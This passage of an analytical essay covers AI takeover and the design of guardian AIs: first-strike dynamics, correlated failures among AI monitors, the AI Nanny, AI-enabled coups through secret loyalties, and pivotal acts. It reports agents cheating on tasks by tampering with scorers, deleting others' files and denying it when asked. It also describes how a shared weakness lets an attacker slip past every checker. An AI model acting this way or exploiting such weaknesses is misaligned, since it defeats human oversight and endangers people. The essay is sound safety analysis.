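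Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and only one round. In the usual two-player version, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. People who play repeatedly often learn to cooperate because a traitor can expect retaliation in the next round. A successful AI attack would leave nobody able to retaliate, which would remove that reason to cooperate. Herd imagines AIs that build weapons in underground factories or in space, where rivals can't watch them, and he notes that it's easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to stop one.

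The risk rises with the number of owners. If each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of ordering such an attack, a group of five has a 63 percent chance of at least one attack within 20 years. A group of 100 has the same chance within a single year. Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely unless they found a new way to coordinate. He hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI will see the danger and agree on a worldwide moratorium.

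His argument holds only if the first attacker would win. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when this would happen in their work on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Let *A* be the time the leading AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, *D* the time its rival needs to prepare a defense, and *L* the rival's lag behind the leader. The leader wins if *A* < *L* + *D*. For example, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare will be ready on day 18, so an attack that takes 10 days succeeds and one that takes 30 days comes too late. If *A* is less than *D*, the attacker wins even against a rival that starts at the same moment.

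The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that a rival without a defense loses permanently. In Herd's scenario, by contrast, the early leaders hold back. One reader found this contradictory, because if the first AI is too weak to stop everyone else from building one, it's hard to see how a later AI could defeat even more rivals. One answer is that the first AI could win, but only through a war its owners refuse to start. A crueler owner might start it later, when weapons were more destructive. This makes Herd's argument consistent, but the argument then depends on a period when an attack could succeed yet would be terrible enough to deter all the early leaders.

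### When attacking doesn't pay

After bombing Margaret Thatcher's hotel in 1984, the IRA said it had to be lucky only once, while its targets had to be lucky always. People in computer security call this imbalance the defender's dilemma. A 2026 essay argues that defenders can often reverse it and create what the security specialist David Bianco calls an "attacker's dilemma". An intruder has to stay hidden through every stage of an attack, while the defenders only have to notice the intruder once.

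The essay draws on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell about "covert" adversaries, who cheat only if they are likely to get away with it. In a simple version of the calculation, an attack is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qB*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *B*), where *G* is what the adversary gains from a successful attack, *B* is what it loses if others catch and punish it, and *q* is the probability that they do. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the attack is irrational when *q* is above 10 percent.

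Larger attacks are also more likely to be detected. If an attack has ten stages and defenders have a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one about 89 percent of the time. Anyone who takes part can expose the attack, as Edward Snowden exposed secret American surveillance programs. Defenders can also keep their methods secret, so that attackers don't know how likely they are to be caught. In this way, states or AIs of similar strength could keep the peace without a ruler above them.

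Herd welcomed the essay but thought its reasoning failed for superintelligence. It assumes that victims survive an attack, can punish the attacker, and can monitor everywhere an attack might come from. A superintelligence could hide factories beyond its rivals' reach and invent weapons that nobody was looking for. He accepted that the reasoning might hold if everyone agreed not to build superintelligence.

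The formula supports his point about punishment. If rivals could do little to the attacker even if they caught it, so that it expects to lose only a hundredth of what it could gain, the chance of detection has to be above 99 percent to deter it. The attacker's dilemma is therefore more convincing for a slow takeover with armies of robots, which thousands of people would see being built, than for a pathogen from a small laboratory.

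### If one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether one superintelligence or many would be safer if each new AI had a 10 percent chance of being aligned. With only one, humanity has a 10 percent chance of getting an aligned AI. With a large number, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in world politics. The philosophers tentatively prefer many AIs but warn that humans could become civilian casualties if the AIs fought long wars.

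Their conclusion depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. Suppose there are 11 equally strong AIs, and whether one is aligned has no effect on whether the others are. The table gives humanity's chance of being safe under different assumptions.

| What safety requires | If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| There is one AI, and it is aligned | 10% | 90% |
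| At least 1 of 11 is aligned | 69% | almost 100% |
| At least 6 of 11 are aligned | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| All 11 are aligned | almost 0% | 31% |

Whether many AIs are safer than one depends largely on the offense-defense balance. If one aligned AI can protect humanity from ten misaligned ones, having many is much safer. If protection takes an aligned majority, having many is safer only when most AIs turn out well. If attack is so easy that one misaligned AI can kill everyone, a single AI is the better gamble whether or not most AIs turn out well.

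However, the AIs' chances of being aligned may not be independent. Suppose every company trains its AI by the same method, and the method has a 10 percent chance of working. Then either all 11 AIs are aligned or none are, and humanity's chance is 10 percent whether there is one AI or many.

The share of AIs that care about people could also shrink over time, even if AIs never fought one another. Millidge argues for having many AIs but worries that competition would favor those that spend the least on humans. Suppose two AIs begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles in size each year, while the other spends some of its income on people and grows by 90 percent a year. After 45 years, the first has about ten times as much as the second. AIs might also change their values as they learned from one another, and Millidge thinks most random changes would make them care less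 about humans.

A law requiring every AI to contribute equally to human welfare would remove this disadvantage. But someone would have to enforce it against the fastest-growing AIs before they became strong enough to resist it.

### What five checkers are worth

Suppose five AIs each check for signs of an attack, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss 0.1^5 of attacks, or one in 100,000. But if 1 percent of attacks exploit a weakness that all five share, all five will miss at least 1 percent, a thousand times as many. Adding more AIs with the same weakness would not bring the miss rate below 1 percent.

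The 1 percent figure applies to attackers, human or AI, who don't know the checkers' weaknesses. An attacker who discovered the shared weakness could exploit it every time.

Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, although mostly on exam questions and similar tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are tempting, so people might also agree on them more often than chance.

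*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found a correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would be expected on fewer than one item in a thousand if their errors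 were independent. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics, which leaves less room for interpretation. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, about two and a half times the rate that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. The estimate is rough because 17 is a small number, but it shows how testing checkers in pairs can understate the risk that they all fail together. A few problems may defeat every model for a reason that the comparisons between pairs don't reveal.

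Detecting an attack is a different task, so these results do not mean that AI guardians would miss 5 percent of attacks. The next generation of models may also easily solve a problem that 67 models cannot solve today. But an attack by a more advanced AI could be too hard for any guardian to detect.

### Finding checkers that differ

Using models from different companies to check one another may not be enough to keep them from making the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

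Mixing strong and weak models helped more. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But weaker models also make more mistakes. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three models from different companies.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together. They measured how similar two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together, since texts with similar patterns take less space to store. They then compared the models' mistakes on separate tests. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs, after allowing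 for chance. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

The way people combine the checkers' judgments also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the models was right. For a guardian, this suggests that any checker should be able to raise an alarm without the agreement of the others. This would also cause more false alarms, as would letting any one of several states halt an AI project.

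Models differ much more in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a file another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so models from the same company can also differ greatly.

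This is encouraging evidence that not all AIs have the same failings to the same degree, and that an AI that rarely cheats might be able to police one that often does. However, the AI doing the policing would also have to recognize cheating by others, which is a separate skill. There may also be no completely reliable model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

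The cheating rates also do not show whether different models cheat on the same occasions. Two models that cheat 0.8 percent and 8 percent of the time will both cheat in 0.064 percent of cases if their behavior is independent. But if the first cheats only when the second does, both will cheat in 0.8 percent of cases, and the second model adds no protection.

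## How much power each answer gives a guardian, and the danger of that power

A group of AIs acting as checkers may fail to catch a misaligned AI, so people may want a more powerful guardian. But a guardian could do a lot without being stronger than everyone else combined. The table lists five possible powers from weakest to strongest. The right one depends on the most dangerous attack the guardian has to stop.

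| Power | State of the balance that would call for it | Who could hold it | Whether people could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying defenses and advice | Defense has the advantage once people have good equipment | Any number of companies and public agencies | Easily, while there are other suppliers |
| Guarding a few scarce inputs | Attack has the advantage, but only for someone with rare materials or machines | Inspectors who answer to several states | Yes, by ending the agreement |
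| Forbidding certain technologies | No adequate defense exists, but only a few visible projects could build the weapon | A coalition of powerful states | Probably, while its members keep their own forces |
| Watching everyone | No adequate defense exists, and almost anyone could build the weapon | National governments under joint supervision | With difficulty, because the system could find its opponents |
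| Overpowering everyone | Defending takes vastly more resources than attacking, or strong states cannot be deterred | One AI, or whoever controls it | Only if the guardian allows it |

### From advice to dominance

An AI that only supplied defenses might design vaccines, find flaws in hospital software, and warn governments about outbreaks. Customers who distrusted it could switch to another, unless one company's AI became far better than the rest. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, compares people's growing need for defensive AI to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a company a few months ahead might build a system that neither its rivals' AIs nor any human institution could defend against. If that system were Anthropic's model Claude, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". A supplier with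 no legal authority could thus become more powerful than an international inspectorate. Keeping several companies at the same level would help, but the blog points out that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

Guarding scarce inputs takes inspectors, records, and the right to seize what people hold illegally. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. The same approach could work for advanced AI chips. It stops working when the inputs are no longer scarce. If ten laboratories could build a dangerous AI today and the number doubled every year, more than 10,000 could build one in ten years. A guardian that began by inspecting a few buildings might eventually have to watch a large part of the population, so starting early could keep its powers smaller.

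A ban may be enough for some technologies that nobody knows how to defend against. Mirror life is an example, as long as only a few advanced laboratories could create it. The danger of a ban depends heavily on who decides what to forbid. A guardian that could ban technologies on its own authority might forbid the tools people would need to remove it, such as independent AI models or secure communications. It would be safer to have one body propose bans, another approve them, and each ban expire unless both renewed it.

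Bostrom's "easy nukes" would call for the power to watch everyone. He argues only for the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but the same surveillance could be used to find dissidents and people with unpopular beliefs. Since a surveillance system would take years to build and a new weapon might appear with only days of warning, he considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on.

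His main reply is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent people from building a worse one in a crisis. He expects that after terrorists had destroyed several great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters in the world, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. This is a good reason to plan safeguards in advance, but a system built in calm times might still drop them in a crisis.

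Surveillance within each country would not be enough if one country refused to take part. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused in order to protect its citizens' privacy. The other countries could impose sanctions on a weak state or invade it, but they might need a decisive strategic advantage to force a state with nuclear weapons to comply. This is the most direct argument from needing surveillance to needing a dominant guardian. It holds only if almost anyone could build the weapon, there is no adequate defense, and a strong state would not cooperate even to save itself.

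### What the law would allow

A guardian's legal position also limits what it can do. A defensive AI could take any of five legal forms:

- A security company can protect its clients' computers and buildings, but it has few rights on anyone else's property.
- A police force has wider powers, but it usually needs evidence of a crime and can act only within its own territory.
- An army can act abroad, though other countries may treat what it does as an act of war. It generally may not fight its own citizens.
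- A security service can operate in secret, at home or abroad, but discovery could start a conflict.
- A sovereign carries out the functions of a state, or advises its leader so closely that it effectively does so. It can do anything the constitution permits.

Suppose a rogue AI steals money from a bank in one country and uses it to rent computers in a data center in another. A security company could strengthen the bank's defenses. The police could investigate the theft but could not raid the data center without the other country's help. An army could destroy the data center, but that might start a war. A security service could secretly break into the computers, though it might be discovered.

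A rogue AI might not break any law, so the police would have no crime to investigate. It could earn money honestly, persuade people to support it, and gradually come to run much of the economy. An owner who agreed that the AI was dangerous could let the guardian shut it down. But some owners might not believe the warning, and others might want their AI to take over because they expected it to govern better than people do.

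A guardian that obeys the law depends on politics. A government with enough public support can already close a dangerous AI project without help from an advanced AI, and a law-abiding guardian could not close one without that support, however intelligent it was. A rogue AI could copy itself onto stolen computers, blackmail officials, and use stolen money to hire people. The guardian would have some advantages of its own, such as public trust, lawful funding, and the cooperation of the authorities.

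These limits also help people take power back. A court can forbid a police operation, and a legislature can cut an army's budget. Governments could give a defensive AI wider powers in an emergency, such as permission to break into foreign computers for ten days unless legislators extended it. The time limit would work only if someone could stop the AI when the permission expired. A guardian strong enough to defy the courts, the army and every foreign government would obey the law only while it chose to.

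Dispersed defense mostly requires security companies and public agencies to supply protection. Shared enforcement requires something closer to an international police force, with states keeping their own armies. A dominant guardian would have the power of a sovereign, even if it were formally an army or an adviser.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a guardian that would hold all five powers, at least for a while. He wanted to delay the Singularity, a period in which AI would improve so fast that nobody could predict the outcome, until people had worked out how to make it go well. His AI Nanny would be smarter than people but would not rapidly improve itself. It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance.

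Goertzel would build the guardian to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. It would hand over control within 200 years.

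He starts from the claims that nobody can stop technological progress, that destruction keeps getting easier, and that people are becoming less able to monitor new dangers. He also thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably shared human values, and that permanently halting new technology would be undesirable. On this view, an AI Nanny would be a necessary evil, like government.

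The claim about difficulty is especially doubtful. According to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. The Nanny would have to understand what a majority would oppose, tell good criticism from manipulation, and keep its goals for two centuries. Goertzel's design avoids the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it rapidly rewrites itself, but the other problems remain.

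Goertzel responded to the worry that the Nanny would become a tyrant by arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and need not apply to an AI with a different design. That is a fair answer to one kind of corruption, but it does not help if the designers get the goals wrong at the start, and Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution to this. The Nanny might even misinterpret its instruction to be open to correction. He thought people should gain experience with the system before giving it much power, and judge it against the alternatives rather than against perfect safety.

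The built-in limits are also weaker than they may seem. The Nanny itself would decide what most people would oppose, and it could still harm a minority with the majority's approval. It would eventually hand control to a more intelligent AI, which would not necessarily return it to people. Until then, the Nanny would have to stay reliable for two hundred years. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of going permanently wrong each year, it would have an 18 percent chance of doing so before the handover.

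Goertzel acknowledged that installing the Nanny would require either the most powerful governments to cooperate much more closely than they do today or one party to act without everyone else's permission. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. Such a Nanny would never give up its power, and its rule could become a form of lock-in.

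One way to reduce the danger would be to replace the Nanny with many narrow programs that recognized weapons, tracked materials and alerted human police. They would be easier to test than a general intelligence and could not make long-term plans. But the officials who ran them would still control a worldwide surveillance system.

### Seizing power through the guardian

A guardian that obeys its operators perfectly could still end people's freedom if the wrong operators gained control of it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

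Coups have always needed human cooperation. The leaders of the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, but they failed within days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds defending the Russian parliament. Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could remove the need for that cooperation.

A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obeyed only that leader. The leader would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to break the law.

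The head of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into its products. A military robot might pass every security test and serve normally for years, then take part in a coup when its maker gave the signal. If AIs with secret loyalties designed later AIs, they could pass those loyalties on.

A few people inside a company or government might have sole access to an AI far better than anyone else at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They could use it to gain power step by step, without openly attacking anyone until they were sure of winning.

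A powerful guardian would make a coup easier, because it would already have the surveillance and force that a coup requires. The plotters would only have to change whom it obeyed. Even an AI aligned with its operators is safe for everyone else only if the operators are accountable or the AI refuses some of their orders.

Davidson and his coauthors want AI companies to adopt rules against helping with coups, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their best models with several independent groups. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

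Buying military AIs from several suppliers can greatly reduce the risk of a coup. Suppose a coup requires control of most of a country's military AIs, and each supplier has a 5 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty to the plotters. The risk is 5 percent with one supplier, but only about 0.1 percent with five independent suppliers of equal size, because at least three would have to be disloyal. If all five build on the same company's model, the risk could still be 5 percent. A single dominant guardian cannot have this protection, because no other system would be strong enough to stop it.

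### The danger of planning to overpower everyone

A plan to build a dominant guardian could cause harm before the guardian exists. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considers an organization that plans to use a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking its competitors, destroying their chips with tiny robots, or threatening them until they give up.

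Critch expects other institutions to distrust such an organization and refuse to work with it. Its staff would have trouble trusting one another as it grew, since any new employee might oppose the plan. If it did develop a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could respond, even if waiting was safer. Competitors who learned of the plan through former employees would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, which would give them reason to race ahead and take more risks.

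Critch agrees that the world cannot safely allow unsafe AGI projects to continue, but he denies that the first careful developer has to stop them by itself. Before building AGI, a company would probably develop other capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. He supports developing ways to disable chips in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, but he objects to AI companies building and using them.

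One reader replied that people who favor a pivotal act usually assume they cannot convince governments or the United Nations to act. If they are right, telling them that humanity should do the job does not give them a plan. Another reader suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other, so a developer with little political support needs a more powerful AI. In the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch concedes that spreading the work over many people and institutions takes more coordination, but he thinks it may involve less extreme risks than one decisive act.

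Events in 2026 give Critch's alternative some support. The United States and China agreed to talks, and rival companies began to discuss shared limits, without any company attacking another. But neither country has accepted binding limits, so readers can still reasonably doubt that persuasion will be enough.

### Losing the means of correction

Even a takeover that went as planned would leave people dependent on one system. Buterin argues that building an AI hegemon, his term for a single dominant AI, could make people less safe by removing the countermeasures they would need if the hegemon became misaligned.

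Buterin also expects political pressure to tie a dominant AI closely to the military, which would make many alignment methods less likely to work. Soldiers need an AI that will deceive and harm an enemy, so simple rules against deception and violence would not be enough. The people in charge might keep the system secret from outside researchers who could find its flaws.

In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the United States slows down long enough to align its leading AI. Buterin points out that even then, it is unclear how humanity would stop depending on the continued alignment of a single superintelligent mind. A dominant guardian might plan to give up its power after the emergency, but people would need a way to enforce that plan if the guardian changed its mind.

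Bostrom recognized a similar danger in global governance of any kind. He described a world order with a "single point of failure", in which a harmful ideology or interest group might capture the government and never allow anyone to try an alternative.

### Why dispersed power may not avoid tyranny

People who expect attack to have a very large advantage have a serious objection to dispersing AI. If anyone with a superintelligent AI can cheaply design a weapon that nobody can stop, dispersing AI gives more people access to that weapon. Deterrence works less well as more people have the weapon, and an attacker could overwhelm even good defenses, for example by releasing two pathogens at once.

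A world with dispersed power might then not stay free for long. It could end in a catastrophe, or frightened survivors could give a ruler emergency powers and never get them back. On this view, humanity can only choose how power becomes concentrated, and whoever seized control in such a crisis might be far worse than a guardian that people had designed in advance.

Some who hold this view expect the United States and China to monopolize the most dangerous AI, but think most people could still live very well. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, rulers could give everyone else as much as the whole world produces today by sharing a thousandth of what they had. Even if most rulers were selfish, a few generous ones might be enough to provide for everyone else. If each ruler had weapons that could devastate the others, the selfish ones could not safely get rid of those who supported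 ordinary people.

This is a plausible argument that concentrated power need not mean poverty, but it is a much weaker argument about freedom. People who depended on their rulers' generosity could be healthy and rich but unable to change their laws or replace those rulers. The argument also relies on several rulers who can restrain one another, which is closer to shared enforcement than to a dominant guardian.

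The reply is strongest if a cheap, unstoppable weapon is coming and people cannot keep its ingredients or designs scarce. If either condition fails, it is better to compare a dominant guardian with a limited one.

### Comparing the risks

A simple calculation can show how dangerous a world without a dominant guardian would have to be to justify creating one. Suppose the guardian has a 10 percent chance of going permanently wrong, by killing everyone or by ruling forever against people's wishes. Otherwise, it removes every other risk of catastrophe. Without the guardian, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, *p*, each year.

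The chance of avoiding catastrophe for *t* years without the guardian is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The two options are equally risky when this equals 90 percent, which happens after ln 0.9 / ln(1 − *p*) years. That is about 10 years if *p* is 1 percent and about 105 years if *p* is 0.1 percent. Someone who cares about the next thousand years would choose the guardian in either case, since even a yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to 63 percent over that time.

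But constant risk is a strong assumption, because better defenses, treaties and alignment methods might make the world safer over time. If the yearly risk starts at *p* and falls smoothly by half every ten years, the total risk over all future time is 1 − e^(−10*p*/ln 2). This is about 13 percent when the risk starts at 1 percent, and about 1.4 percent when it starts at 0.1 percent. The dominant guardian is then only slightly safer than no guardian if the risk starts at 1 percent, and about seven times as risky if it starts at 0.1 percent.

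A limited guardian could be better than either. Suppose an international inspectorate has only a 1 percent chance of going permanently wrong but removes just half of the other risk. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe or permanent tyranny over a century.

| Yearly risk without a guardian | No guardian | Limited guardian | Dominant guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 40% | 10% |
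| Stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 13% | 7.9% | 10% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years | 1.4% | 1.7% | 10% |

In this example, the dominant guardian is the safest choice for the next century only if the risk is high and stays high. If the risk is low and falling, even the limited guardian does slightly more harm than good.

The percentages are invented, and the comparison favors the dominant guardian by assuming that it removes all other risk immediately, that nobody starts a war to prevent its creation, and that its chance of going wrong never grows. If it also had a 0.1 percent chance each year of being captured or corrupted, it would never break even with a steady outside risk of 0.1 percent a year.

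Other assumptions count against the guardian. The calculation treats permanent tyranny as just as bad as extinction, though many people would prefer a comfortable life under an unremovable ruler to death. It also assumes that a world without a guardian stays free until a catastrophe happens. If that world could also fall under a permanent dictator, the chance of that belongs in *p* and strengthens the case for a guardian. On the other hand, some catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild, and those would be less serious than a permanent loss of choice.

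The guardian's 10 percent may be the most uncertain number. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI and observed it for a century, so a government deciding whether to create a guardian would have little basis for choosing between 1 percent and 50 percent. Another advantage of a limited guardian is that people could learn from its mistakes and change its powers.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. The report relied on people familiar with internal discussions.

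The argument for letting AI decide how to prevent disasters resembles the one for self-driving cars. Once the evidence shows that AI drives more safely than people, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. If AI could also prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide might seem irrational or even unethical.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depended, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

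Two executives at competing companies objected to the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that it was extremely common for people concerned with AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

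Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently.

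Anthropic's chief executive thought the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that automation might sometimes have to slow down or stop, for example when AI was developing its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

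Amodei also accused rival executives, without naming them, of using phrases like "human control and agency" as marketing while building much the same products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. The companies compete for customers and political support, so each has a reason to present itself as the defender of human control. Castro observes that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are quite similar.

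The distinction between governing and completing a task works well for driving but is harder to apply to a guardian. An AI told to prevent every engineered pandemic would be completing a task, but to do so it might have to decide which experiments scientists could do and whom the police should detain. Taken literally, Amodei's principle about security rules out accepting a dominant guardian without democratic consent, even if it would lower the total risk.

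Consent would also have to stay meaningful after people gave it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A parliament might then keep the legal right to switch off its guardian but be unable to tell whether doing so would prevent or cause a catastrophe.
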